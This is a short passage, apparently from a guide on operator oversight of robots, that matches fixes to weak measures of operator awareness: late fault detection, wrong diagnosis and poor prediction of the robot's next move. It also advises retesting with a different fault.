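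The fix depends on which of the three measures is poor. If operators notice faults late, the robots may need to report more of them. If operators notice faults quickly but name the wrong cause, the display probably lacks the evidence to tell the possible causes apart. If operators understand the robot's current state but predict its next move badly, they may need more practice with its software, or software that shows the next move. After making a change, the team should repeat the test with a different fault, because the operators will remember the old one.
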